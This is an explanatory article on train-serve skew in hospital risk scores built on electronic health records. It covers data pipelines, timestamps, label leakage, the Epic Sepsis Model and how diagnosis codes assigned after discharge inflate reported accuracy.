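# Train-serve skew in clinical risk scores built on electronic health records

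## How a patient's record becomes a risk score

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to suffer a particular event, such as an infection, a cardiac arrest or death, within a given period. Most large American hospitals now compute such scores automatically, using a statistical model that takes its inputs from the electronic health record. Developers train the model on the records of past patients, which no longer change, but the hospital runs it on the records of current patients, which staff are still filling in. Train-serve skew is a difference between the inputs used in training and those used in care, for the same patient and the same moment, caused by how or when a program reads the data. It can make a model less accurate in use than it was in testing, even if the patients and their care have not changed.

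### The record and the score

*Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, from the US government's health IT office, defines an electronic health record as a digital version of a patient's paper chart. Providers add to it over time, and it includes diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and physicians' notes. A typical risk score uses only the record's structured data: codes, numbers, dates and entries that staff pick from lists.

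A well-documented example is a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals and can kill. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed the model at University of Michigan Health, a hospital with over 1,000 beds. Every day, it estimates the risk that each adult inpatient who meets the study's criteria will develop the infection during the rest of their stay. A warning a few days ahead would give staff time to isolate the patient or reconsider the antibiotics.

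The team trained the model on 175,934 admissions between 2013 and 2017. In 1,589 of them, or 0.9%, the patient developed the infection. For each day of a stay, the team turned the record into answers to 8,070 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is on a certain drug, has been on a certain ward, or has a laboratory value in the highest fifth of all values. About two thirds of the questions concern medications, either current or from hospital visits in the previous 90 days. The answer is "no" both when the patient never received a drug and when the nurse has not entered it yet. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each question a weight, adds up the weights of the questions answered "yes", and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

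### From the bedside to the training extract

Every item in a patient's record starts with a person or a device. A nurse types in a temperature, a monitor transmits a heart rate, or the laboratory's computer sends back a result. These entries go into the operational database behind the screens that clinicians use all day. Michigan and the other hospitals whose data routes appear below use record software from Epic, which calls this database Chronicles.

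An operational database is good at fetching one patient's chart, but querying it for the potassium values of 100,000 patients could slow the screens for everybody else. Hospitals therefore copy the data overnight into a separate reporting database, which Epic calls Clarity. In this process, called extraction, transformation and loading (ETL), a program pulls out the new entries, reshapes them to fit the reporting database's tables, and writes them there. Penn Medicine's *Epic Clarity* describes a reporting database of over 18,000 tables that is loaded from midnight until 7:30 in the morning, Monday to Saturday, and cannot be used during the load. Because there is no load on Sunday, Monday's carries 48 hours of data, and an entry from Saturday afternoon first appears in a report on Monday.

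Researchers usually work in a research warehouse, which a second ETL job fills from the reporting database. At Michigan, the nightly job moved most of the record from Chronicles to Clarity, and another job, run at varying times, moved it from Clarity to the research warehouse. Data typically reached the warehouse between one day and one week after being entered in the record. But admissions, discharges and transfers went directly to the warehouse through their own interface, as did results from the laboratory's separate computer system.

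Other hospitals have the same chain with different delays. According to STARR's *Electronic Health Record*, a guide to Stanford's research data repository, the repository's raw copy is at most 12 hours behind the hospital's Clarity database. Each night, UC Davis Health copies data from Chronicles to Clarity and then from Clarity to a warehouse. At Vanderbilt, VUMC's *Data Resources* lists nightly updates for Clarity and monthly updates for the research copies.

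The reshaping also changes what the data contain. Stanford's repository drops some patients and some kinds of encounter before researchers get access. Its research warehouses also leave out records that arrive from other hospitals running Epic, although by STARR's estimate about a quarter of its patients have such records. Those records do reach Chronicles, so a live query could well return them, even though a model trained on the research warehouse would never have had them as input.

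The training extract is the set of past records that a developer pulls from the warehouse, often years after the patients went home. By then, every result has arrived. If the developer sorts the data by the time of the blood draw, each result appears at that time, even if the laboratory took a week to report it.

### From the bedside to the live score

Live scoring runs the model on a current patient's record as it stands at that moment, called the prediction time. A trigger, such as a new laboratory result or a 24-hour timer, starts a query that collects the patient's data. Software packages the data into a message for the prediction service, which returns a score that clinicians see as an alert or a flag in the chart. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial, describes this sequence. In its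 description, the live system repeats the extraction and preparation steps from training exactly, typically by reusing the same code.

Michigan could not quite follow this ideal, because the warehouse did not hold medications or laboratory values for current stays soon enough for a daily score. The team therefore built a second, near-real-time route. Custom web services fetch medications, vital signs and ward locations from the record and write them to dedicated tables with a delay of under eight hours. A typical nursing shift lasts eight hours, so that is roughly the longest a nurse would take to write up something that is not urgent. The model also needs the patient's history, which still came from the warehouse.

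| Input | Route to the training extract | Route to the live score |
|---|---|---|
| Medications and vital signs | Chronicles, then Clarity, then the research warehouse; one day to one week | Custom web services to near-real-time tables; under eight hours |
| Laboratory results | Laboratory interface to the warehouse | Laboratory interface to the near-real-time tables |
| History from earlier visits | Research warehouse | Research warehouse, with the near-real-time tables filling in the most recent days |
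| Who counts as an inpatient | Patient class codes | The hospital's live census |

After these steps, Ötles and colleagues applied the same preprocessing code to both sets of data, but the two sets already differed when they reached it. The team ran the model this way from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing the scores to any clinicians.

Stanford also uses different databases for training and prediction. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for putting researchers' models into the hospital's record software. Developers train on the research warehouse, but the system queries Chronicles directly at prediction time. A clinician's click can trigger a prediction, for instance when ordering a laboratory test, or the system can score a whole ward on a timer, perhaps every fifteen minutes. Because the warehouse lies several ETL jobs downstream of Chronicles, the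 two describe the same item differently, and the team had to write a mapping between them so that each input means the same thing in training and in use. Someone has to write such a mapping, and keep it correct, for every input the model has.

### Three times for one blood test

Whether two routes give the same answer depends on when one asks, and each entry in a record has at least three times that matter. Event time is when something happened to the patient. Entry time is when a person or machine filed it in the record. Availability time is when the scoring system could first read it.

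*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Staff drew blood for a thyroid test 40.10 hours after the patient's admission, and the laboratory stored the result at hour 48.07. A risk score calculated at hour 44.08 could not have used that result. But in an extract sorted by event time, here the time of the blood draw, the result appears about four hours before the prediction.

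MIMIC itself has only two of the three times. MIMIC's *labevents* defines "charttime" as, usually, the moment when staff took the specimen, and "storetime" as the moment when the result became available in the laboratory system, where care providers could look it up. There is no field for when a risk score could have read it. Yang and colleagues use storetime as the availability time, which is about the best the data allow, but a hospital's live feed adds a delay of its own. Suppose that the tables behind the score next refreshed at hour 50:

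| | What happened | Hours after admission |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | Staff drew the blood | 40.10 |
| Entry time | The laboratory filed the result | 48.07 |
| Availability time | The score's tables refreshed (supposed) | 50.00 |

At hour 49 a doctor could have read the result on the screen while the score was still running without it.

Gaps of this kind are normal in hospital records. In the small demonstration subset of MIMIC-IV, Yang and colleagues found that 71% of timed events became available only after they had occurred. Most of the gaps are short, however. According to MIMIC's documentation, laboratory results usually take 4 to 12 hours to come back, so at any one prediction time only the most recent results are missing. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for predicting diagnoses at hospital admission, filtered MIMIC-IV by storetime instead of charttime. This removed 2.7% of laboratory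 results and 19.3% of radiology reports, but it changed the input for 25.9% of encounters.

Bedside observations have the same gap because of how staff chart them. Albu and colleagues give the example of a nurse who enters a wound-care observation at 10:13 and records its time as 8:20, an estimate of when the visit took place. Intensive care units also keep a habit from paper charts, which divided the day into hourly blocks. According to MIMIC's guide to its time columns, staff may chart a measurement from 04:23 under 04:00, and they may not validate a heart rate charted at 04:00 until 04:40.

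Fields in the same row can also become available at different times. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), which presents a system that searches patient records for evidence, reports that a row in MIMIC-IV can combine an event time with fields that staff complete later. A treatment's row may include its starting time along with the total amount and duration, which nobody could have known until the treatment ended. Filtering rows by event time would let those later fields through.

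### Why hospital databases overwrite values

An entry may also change after it first becomes available. In FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, a test result can be preliminary, then final, then amended. HL7's *Resource Observation*, the part of the standard that covers test results, provides an "effective" time, usually when the specimen was collected, and an "issued" time, when "this version" of the result became available to providers. Each version may have its own issued time.

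A hospital database usually keeps only the latest version of each entry. According to Albu and colleagues, most record systems keep no full history of modifications, and even where one exists, the people who build extracts rarely include it. A laboratory value may pass through a preliminary result, an update, a technologist's check and a specialist's final validation, though the number itself seldom changes. A home address may change several times over the years, and the extract will typically contain the most recent one with the date of its last modification. The timestamp on such a field shows when it was last edited, but not when it was first filled or what it contained before.

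Overwriting old values makes sense for the hospital. A doctor about to prescribe needs the corrected weight, and an old wrong one beside it would get in the way. A billing department needs the final list of diagnoses to send to the payer. When a treatment plan changes, staff update the start and end dates of the drug order. Ötles and colleagues point out that overwriting may matter little for care but cause real trouble for anyone who trains a model on the resulting data. They describe the problem as trying to capture "a moving target with a single snapshot." At Michigan, most changes happened within 30 days of discharge, so a training extract from years later consists almost entirely of final values. The live score uses whatever values are in the record when it runs. A hospital can keep dated copies of its tables, but they won't recover values overwritten before it started keeping them.

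### What the accuracy figures measure

Studies of risk scores report a few performance measures, and skew does not affect them all in the same way. Corbin and colleagues divide the usual measures into those that depend on a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm, those that don't, and those of calibration, which assess whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Five invented patients are enough to show how these measures work.

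| Patient | Score | Infected? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Yes | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | Yes | 0.49 |
| C | 0.40 | No | 0.16 |
| D | 0.20 | No | 0.04 |
| E | 0.10 | No | 0.01 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures ranking: it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Here there are six such pairs. A outranks C, D and E, while B outranks D and E but not C, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

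Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. With a threshold of 0.35, the model flags A and C, but only A has the infection, so the positive predictive value is 50%. It depends heavily on how common the event is. At Michigan, about 0.7% of patients in the live year developed the infection, and the team had set the threshold to flag the top 5% of an earlier year's scores. If the distribution of scores stayed the same, 10,000 patients would produce about 70 infections and 500 alarms. Even a model that caught every infection would then be right in only 14% of its alarms, so a low positive predictive value for a rare event does not necessarily mean the model is bad.

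Calibration is how closely scores match actual frequencies. Of all patients with a score near 20%, about 20% should have the event. Five patients are too few to check this properly, but their average score of 0.36 is close to the actual rate of two in five. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting an infection as 1 and no infection as 0, so lower is better. For the five patients it is 0.148. Brier scores for different diseases are hard to compare because they depend on how common the event is. The Michigan team used each patient's highest daily score of the whole stay, which will tend to overstate the risk for people who stay long.

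If a fault halved all five scores, the ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.227 and the 0.35 threshold would flag only A. Suppose instead that only B's score is wrong, because one of B's laboratory results has not arrived. B scores 0.15, where the training extract would have given 0.30. B now ranks below D as well as C, so the AUROC drops to 0.67. The Brier score worsens to 0.195, and the positive predictive value stays at 50% because B was already below the threshold.

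## What train-serve skew is and what it is not

In the five-patient example, the skew was the difference in patient B's inputs. The fall in AUROC was an effect of that skew, but other faults could have caused the same fall.

### A formal definition

Let R(s) be a patient's record as it reads at time s, and let t be the prediction time. A program, g, turns the record into the model's inputs, which engineers call features. In live scoring, the program reads the record at t itself:

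live input = g_live(R(t), t)

The developer builds the training extract at a much later time, S. A program then reads the finished record and tries to reconstruct the inputs for t:

training input = g_train(R(S), t)

Train-serve skew exists when these two inputs differ. This can happen because the record changed between t and S, because the two programs process the same record differently, or both. The programs may have different code or read the record from different tables.

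Even if g_train discards everything dated after t, it can still include results that arrived after t, because the dates are usually event times, as with the thyroid test.

It helps to imagine a third input, g_train(R(t), t). This is what the training code would have produced from the as-of view, the record as the scoring system could read it at t. For a numerical feature, the skew then splits into two parts:

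training input − live input = [g_train(R(S), t) − g_train(R(t), t)] + [g_train(R(t), t) − g_live(R(t), t)]

The bracket containing S is the part due to later changes in the record. The other bracket is the part due to code and sources.

Suppose a feature counts a patient's potassium tests in the past 24 hours, and the score runs at noon. Staff drew blood at 14:00 yesterday and at 06:00 and 11:00 today, but the laboratory didn't file the last result until 13:00. The training code, run years later, counts three tests, although it would have counted two at noon. The live code counts one, because its programmer took "the past 24 hours" to mean "since midnight". The skew is two tests, one from the late result and one from the programmer's mistake. Almeida, in a guide to real-time models at the bank Nubank, describes the same mistake in a credit score that counts a customer's recent transfers.

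The two parts can also cancel each other out. If the live code instead looked back 36 hours and found an extra test from early yesterday, both inputs would be three, and this patient would show no skew despite two faults.

Michigan's infection model had both kinds of difference. Both routes received the same ward locations from the record software but transformed the location codes inconsistently. The team could remove this difference in g by using the same processing code for both routes. The flags that mark a laboratory result as abnormal could also appear up to a day after the result itself. This change in R would remain even with identical code.

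The definition concerns inputs, so skew does not necessarily reduce accuracy. If the model gives a feature no weight, an error in that feature does not change the score. The definition also requires a pair of inputs to compare. When the live system scores a patient whom the training extract would have excluded, there is no pair, and the problem is which patients get scored. Almeida counts these cases as skew too. They need a separate check because comparing matched inputs cannot detect them.

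### Where the term comes from

The term comes from machine-learning engineering, where it is usually "training-serving skew". Serving a model means running it to answer requests. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide by Martin Zinkevich that was online by January 2017, defines the skew as a difference between performance during training and during serving, and lists three causes. This definition is broader than the one above.

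One cause is a discrepancy in how the training and serving programs handle data, which is a difference in g. Another is a change in the data between training and serving, which includes changes in R as well as ordinary drift. The guide's example is a table that lists how many comments or clicks each document has received. If a developer looks up a document in that table at training time, the counts may differ from those the live model saw. The third cause is a feedback loop, in which a model influences the data it later learns from. For example, if doctors treat patients earlier because of a sepsis alert, later records contain high-risk patients who never fell ill. Under the narrower definition, that is a change in care, which counts as drift.

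According to the guide, the same example should give exactly the same result in training and in serving, so a discrepancy "probably indicates an engineering error." Almeida mainly blames miscommunication between the people who build a model and those who deploy it. In a hospital, the inputs can also differ when the code is correct and the staff are doing their jobs properly. For example, a nurse may chart a round of temperatures after finishing it, and a coder may settle the diagnoses after discharge.

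In medicine, Ötles and colleagues called the same problem "infrastructure shift". They defined it as changes due to differences in how data are extracted and transformed for retrospective and real-time analyses, and contrasted it with "temporal shift", meaning changes in patients and clinical workflows. They extracted the live year's data again through the retrospective route, which let them split the loss of accuracy between the two shifts. They also count the constant editing of the record among the causes of infrastructure shift, so their term covers both R and g, like train-serve skew.

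### Temporal drift

Temporal drift is change in the patients, their care, or how staff measure and code things. It would occur even if training and live data came through the same route. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) divides it into the usual statistical categories. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, for instance because a hospital starts to admit older patients. In a prior probability shift, the frequency of the outcome, p(y), changes. In a concept shift, the risk for the same inputs, p(y|x), changes, perhaps because a better treatment has arrived.

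A well-known source of drift is the American switch in October 2015 from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use to code diagnoses. The number of codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro trained models on each year of MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital, and tested them on every year. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the switch, and the switch coincided with a loss of accuracy, even though the study had first grouped the codes of both revisions into common chapters.

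All of these probabilities describe populations. Skew is a difference between two versions of the inputs for one patient at one moment, so it can be fully present on the day of launch.

Drift and skew are easy to confuse because both can make live inputs look different from the training extract. Suppose 40% of patients in the extract have a certain drug on their record but only 30% of live patients do. Doctors may have started to prescribe it less, which is drift, or nurses may be charting it after the score has run, which is skew. It is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone. Drift can also cause skew. For example, if nurses on a ward start charting at the end of the shift, the live record lags further behind the final one.

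### Label leakage

The label is the outcome a model learns to predict. Label leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that reveals the outcome and would not be available at prediction time. The usual advice for avoiding it is the "no time machine" rule, which forbids inputs from after the prediction time.

*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (Davis, Matheny and colleagues, 2023) argues that the rule is not enough. It proposes judging a model's inputs by the cadence, perspective and applicability of its predictions. For a sepsis score, that could mean asking how often it runs, whose decision it should inform, and which patients it is for. An antibiotic order could be a good input to a score that forecasts demand for intensive-care beds, but it is much more dubious in a score meant to alert the doctor who placed the order.

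A model trained on an input that would not exist at prediction time will also have skew once it goes live. But leakage can occur without skew when it comes from the choice of training examples. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko et al., 2024) describes a common case, in which a developer uses the stays of sepsis patients only up to the onset of sepsis but uses everyone else's whole stay. Time since admission then partly reveals the outcome, because late days in the training data come mostly from patients without sepsis. The model learns a false association between time since admission and sepsis, even if the live system computes that time exactly as the training code did.

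Skew without leakage is common. If a clerk corrects a home address after discharge, the training extract and the live record differ, but the correction is usually unrelated to whether the patient caught an infection.

### Ordinary missing data

Many fields in a hospital record are empty because nobody ordered the test or asked the question. If a field is empty at t and still empty at S, both inputs are the same and there is no skew, although the missing value may still be a problem for the model. Skew arises when somebody fills the field between t and S. It also arises when the field is empty in both records but the programs represent the gap differently. Almeida gives the example of a training program that marks an absent value as "null", meaning unknown, while the live program writes zero.

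Late entries can mislead a model as well as deprive it of data, because a missing value can itself carry information. Suppose doctors order a lactate test, often a sign that they suspect sepsis, for 30 of 100 patients. The training extract contains all 30 results, so a missing result always means that no doctor ordered the test. If 10 results are still outstanding when the live score runs, 80 patients have no result, including 10 whose doctors were worried enough to order the test. A model that has learned to treat a missing result as reassuring will underestimate the risk for those 10 patients. Filling in an average value, a standard remedy for missing data, would not distinguish them from the 70 patients for whom no test was ordered.

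Almeida suggests a rule of thumb for gaps in live data. If a feature is empty for every live case but not in training, the developer may have trained on information that was only available after the time of prediction. If it is empty for only some live cases, the cause may be a timeout or a software error. The advice about completely empty features also works well in hospitals. The advice about partly empty features is less reliable there, because staff may simply fill in the feature late.

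### Five hard cases

A few examples show where the definitions overlap. The test in each is whether the live input and the training input agree for the same patient and time.

| Case | Do the inputs agree? | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory adopts a new assay that gives higher values | Yes | Temporal drift |
| The live feed sends weights in pounds, the extract has kilograms | No, because of g | Skew |
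| A nurse takes a temperature at 08:00 and enters it at 10:30; the score runs at 09:00 | No, because of R | Skew |
| A coder assigns a cardiac-arrest code after discharge | No, because of R | Skew and label leakage |
| A doctor orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis before the score runs | Yes | Neither skew nor leakage in the strict sense |

The change of assay is drift, because the measurement itself has changed and both routes carry the new values correctly. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, name changes in measurement as one reason why a model's accuracy varies. Skew may follow if the laboratory gives the assay a new code and the warehouse team adds it to its mapping but the live team forgets. The extract will then contain results that the live model never receives.

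The unit error comes from the data feed, not from a change in the patients. The feed sends a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 154 pounds, and the model processes the number as kilograms. If the error starts after launch, the average weight in the live data will jump and drift-monitoring software may raise an alarm, but if the feed has sent pounds since launch, there will be no jump to detect.

In the late temperature example, the two programs can be identical. The entry is a backfill, because staff added it later under an earlier time. Such an entry usually carries little information about the outcome. But suppose a patient's heart stops at 09:30 and staff then complete the chart for the preceding hours. The extract will contain an unusually full set of observations just before the arrest, and a model could learn to associate that fullness with arrest, which would be leakage as well as skew.

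*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "temporal label leakage" for a model's use of an input before it is available. It describes a hypothetical patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. Early in the stay, the live record contains only the pain. The training extract attaches the final codes to the whole admission, so a model that predicts death from the first day's data would already have the cardiac-arrest code among its inputs.

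### The Epic Sepsis Model

The antibiotic order is the hardest of the five cases, and it has a well-studied example. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and its inputs included antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, when Epic developed the model it defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore learning to predict clinicians' response to sepsis, partly from the antibiotics that were part of that response.

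Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then recalculated the model's accuracy with different cut-off times, using the highest score before the cut-off in each stay and counting a score of six or more as an alarm.

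| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Blood cultures mattered most, because the AUROC was 0.53 using only scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 using only scores from before the order for fluids.

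The orders themselves may not explain all of the decline. The record contains less of everything earlier in a stay, and Kamran and colleagues found significantly fewer laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment than when patients met the criteria. Comparing patients by their highest score may also make the model look worse, because patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours into the stay, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had longer to produce a high score by chance. Still, the model failed to predict sepsis well before anyone suspected it, which is when an alert is most useful.

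Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, and many people in the field would agree. It does not meet the strict definition of leakage, because the order is in the record when the live score runs. It is not skew either, because the training extract and the live record both contain the order. The problem is that the score comes too late to give the doctor new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) quotes Tjandra making the same point about evaluation, that data from after the clinician suspects sepsis can make a model look strong without showing that it would help.

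The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Even if a hospital rebuilt its training data exactly as the record stood at every prediction time, the antibiotic order would still be in it. The developer has to drop such inputs, or at least test the model on scores calculated before the orders were placed.

Later sepsis models do better on this test. Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. However, according to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the original version in August 2025.

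The result also depends on which clinical orders a study uses as cut-offs and how it defines sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found little or no loss of AUROC when it excluded scores after the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. But under one common definition of sepsis, excluding scores after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75.

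### Why a later test set cannot reveal skew

Developers normally train a model on part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. A more careful version sets aside the most recent data for testing. Google's guide recommends that if the training data end on January 5, the model be tested on data from January 6 onward. Such a test can expose drift, as well as a model that has memorized its training examples.

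A test set drawn from the same extract cannot expose skew, because its inputs are also g_train(R(S), t). Choosing later patients changes t, but the same code still reads the same finished record. The test never uses the live input, g_live(R(t), t). If the potassium results are complete in the extract, they are complete in the test set too, and the model scores well with results it would have lacked at the bedside.

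Published studies show that a later test set also misses leakage, because it comes from the same kind of finished record as the training data. When Ramadan and colleagues tested on the latest fifth of admissions, models that used only discharge codes still reached an AUROC of about 0.97. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticized a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure and had performed very well on unseen data from the following year. Its inputs included drugs for high blood pressure, so testing on another year of data did not correct the flaw. Fernández-Narro's comparison across twelve years of MIMIC-IV used each admission's own diagnosis codes to predict death during that admission. Every year came from the same kind of finished record, so the comparison could detect drift between years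 but not the difference between any of those years and a live feed.

Testing a model at another hospital does not detect train-serve skew if that hospital's data also come from a data warehouse extract. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good results in one external validation are not enough to call a model validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. Even if neither varied, a program could still read the record differently on the ward than in the test.

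There is a partial exception when t falls in the last few weeks before S, because the record has had little time to change and R(S) is still close to R(t). At Michigan, where most edits came within 30 days of discharge, a test set from the final days of an extract would have contained some unfinished records. But it would also have contained few patients, some without a known outcome yet, and it would still have passed through g_train, so it would not have revealed a difference in code.

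Detecting skew therefore requires live data, but a drop in live accuracy from last year's test does not prove skew, since the patients may have changed. The comparison has to use the same patients and prediction times and vary only the route through which a program reads their records.

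## Codes that are assigned or revised after the prediction

Most of the diagnosis codes in a training extract are assigned after the patient goes home, through a billing process that can continue for weeks. A developer can therefore expect skew in these codes even before comparing live and historical data.

### How a hospital stay gets its codes

During the stay, doctors record a reason for admission and keep a problem list, a running list of the patient's current and long-term conditions. Some hospitals also assign provisional billing codes then to estimate the payment, and update them as the doctors learn more. According to Albu and colleagues, professional coders typically assign the ICD diagnosis codes for reimbursement after discharge, and only rarely during the stay. The codes do not show when a doctor made each diagnosis.

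According to *diagnoses_icd*, the documentation for MIMIC-IV's diagnosis table, trained staff determine the diagnoses by reading signed clinical notes, and the hospital bills for them on discharge. The table has columns for the patient, the stay, the code and the code's rank on the bill, but none for time. The rank follows billing rules, which for sepsis require the infectious agent to come first and sepsis second. A doctor's problem list need not follow that order, so an input such as "first-listed diagnosis" could differ between training and use even if sepsis were on both lists.

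Procedure codes usually carry the date of the procedure rather than the date the code was entered. A coder who reviews a stay for billing may add a code for a catheter insertion after discharge and date it to the day of the insertion. In an extract sorted by date, the code will appear on that day, although no live score could have used it then. Albu and colleagues point out that in other cases staff enter the same code right after the procedure. A developer therefore cannot correct the dates by adding a fixed delay. Some procedures never get a code. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* searched the discharge summaries of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with abdominal conditions for procedures, because the coded table often lacked essential ones, including surgeries.

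Software then sorts the whole stay into a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, which largely determines what the payer owes. One version, APR DRG, also rates the severity of the illness and the risk of death. These ratings depend on the patient's diagnoses, major procedures and other clinical data, according to a handout from ForwardHealth (2023), Wisconsin's public health coverage program. MIMIC's *drgcodes* table has a column for each rating but, again, none for time. If a developer used the mortality column to predict death in hospital, the model's input would include another program's estimate of the risk of death, computed from codes that nobody had assigned at prediction time.

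Even these codes may change, since a payer can dispute them. Researchers who need recent codes also have to allow for delays. *Diagnostic accuracy of the international classification of disease “I26” code*, a study of the code for a blood clot in the lung, used data from a surveillance network of 91 emergency departments. Every Sunday, the network imported all the codes for the past week's visits, then imported them again 30 days later because charting, billing and coding often run late.

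### One patient in two records

A hypothetical patient comes in with weakness in one arm. Doctors suspect a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain and keep the patient for observation. On day 2 a scan shows a stroke, and they admit the patient as an inpatient. On day 4 the patient inhales food and develops pneumonia, and a nurse places a feeding tube. The patient goes home on day 9, and a coder finishes the codes on day 14.

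| | Live record, day 1 | Live record, day 5 | Training extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Arm weakness | Stroke and pneumonia, on the problem list | Codes for stroke and pneumonia, undated |
| Patient class | Observation | Inpatient | Inpatient |
| Code for the feeding tube | None | None | Present, dated day 4 |
| Payment group | None | 64, provisional | 64, undated |

In the extract, the diagnoses, class and payment group apply to the whole stay. A developer who joins these fields to a row of inputs for day 1 will include a pneumonia that began on day 4. The payment group also reflects the pneumonia. In the list published by NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, group 66 covers strokes without complications and group 64 covers those with major complications. On day 2, the right provisional group would have been 66. A model that received 64 for that day would have information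 about the pneumonia two days before it started.

Converting the data to another format can move codes even earlier. OMOP is a common format that lets researchers combine records from different hospitals. MIMIC's diagnoses date from the end of the hospital stay, but a conversion program described in reprodICU's *WIP OMOP CDM v5 4 FORMAT* assigns them to the end of each intensive care stay within it. If a patient left intensive care on day 3 and the hospital on day 12, a complication from day 10 would be dated to day 3. For codes without a time, Albu and colleagues instead suggest using the end of the admission.

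### How well final codes predict death

Ramadan and colleagues measured how much the final codes reveal about whether a patient died. They used data on 180,640 patients and 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV. Many patients had several admissions, so the death rate depends on which of the two one counts. Among the patients, 8,573 died in hospital, or 4.7%. Among the admissions, 8,417 ended in death, or 2.0%. (The two counts of deaths ought to match, since nobody dies twice, but the paper does not explain the difference of 156.)

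The team trained its models on the earliest 70% of admissions, used the next 10% to tune them, and tested them on the last 20%. It dropped patients from the later sets if they also had an admission in the training set. The team used only diagnosis codes as inputs, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and medications to isolate what the codes contribute. Besides a logistic regression, it trained a random forest and an XGBoost model, which both combine many decision trees.

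| Model | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Two most important codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.976 (0.973–0.980) | Subdural hemorrhage with deep coma; cardiac arrest |
| Random forest | 0.971 (0.967–0.974) | Palliative care; do-not-resuscitate status |
| XGBoost | 0.973 (0.968–0.977) | Do-not-resuscitate status; acute respiratory failure |

According to Ramadan and colleagues, these results are better than those of published models trained on the same data with many more kinds of input. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, other codes being equal, which would raise a 2% risk to 82%. A code for brain death, which is no use for predicting death, multiplied the odds by 113, and one for palliative care multiplied them by 98. The figure for subdural hemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, was 390, but its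 confidence interval runs from 29 to 5,284.

The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important code in the XGBoost model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems once a patient is stable, so the code may indicate a low risk. If so, the model had learned from a documentation habit, and most of that documentation would not exist yet on day 1.

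Some of the 0.97, though, reflects facts that were already true when patients were admitted. A ruptured abdominal aneurysm was also among the strongest codes, and it is usually the reason the patient came to the hospital. Some patients arrive with a do-not-resuscitate order. A live model could legitimately use such facts if it had a source for them other than the final codes. The study cannot separate them from later complications, because MIMIC contains only the final set of codes and no log of changes. For the same reason, the team could not run its models on the codes that existed on day 1, so it did not measure how a deployed model would perform. A model that used only codes would have almost no information at first, while one that also used vital signs and laboratory results might lose much less performance.

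To see how common the practice is, the team also searched Google Scholar for studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted them by citations per year, and took the first 100 that built a prediction model. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. The codes date from the end of the stay, which is documented for both databases.

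This count does not show how heavily each of the 37 studies relied on the codes. A model that used only a code for diabetes has a much smaller problem than one that used a code for cardiac arrest. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the practice is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which tend to be less well documented, but they acknowledge having no evidence for this.

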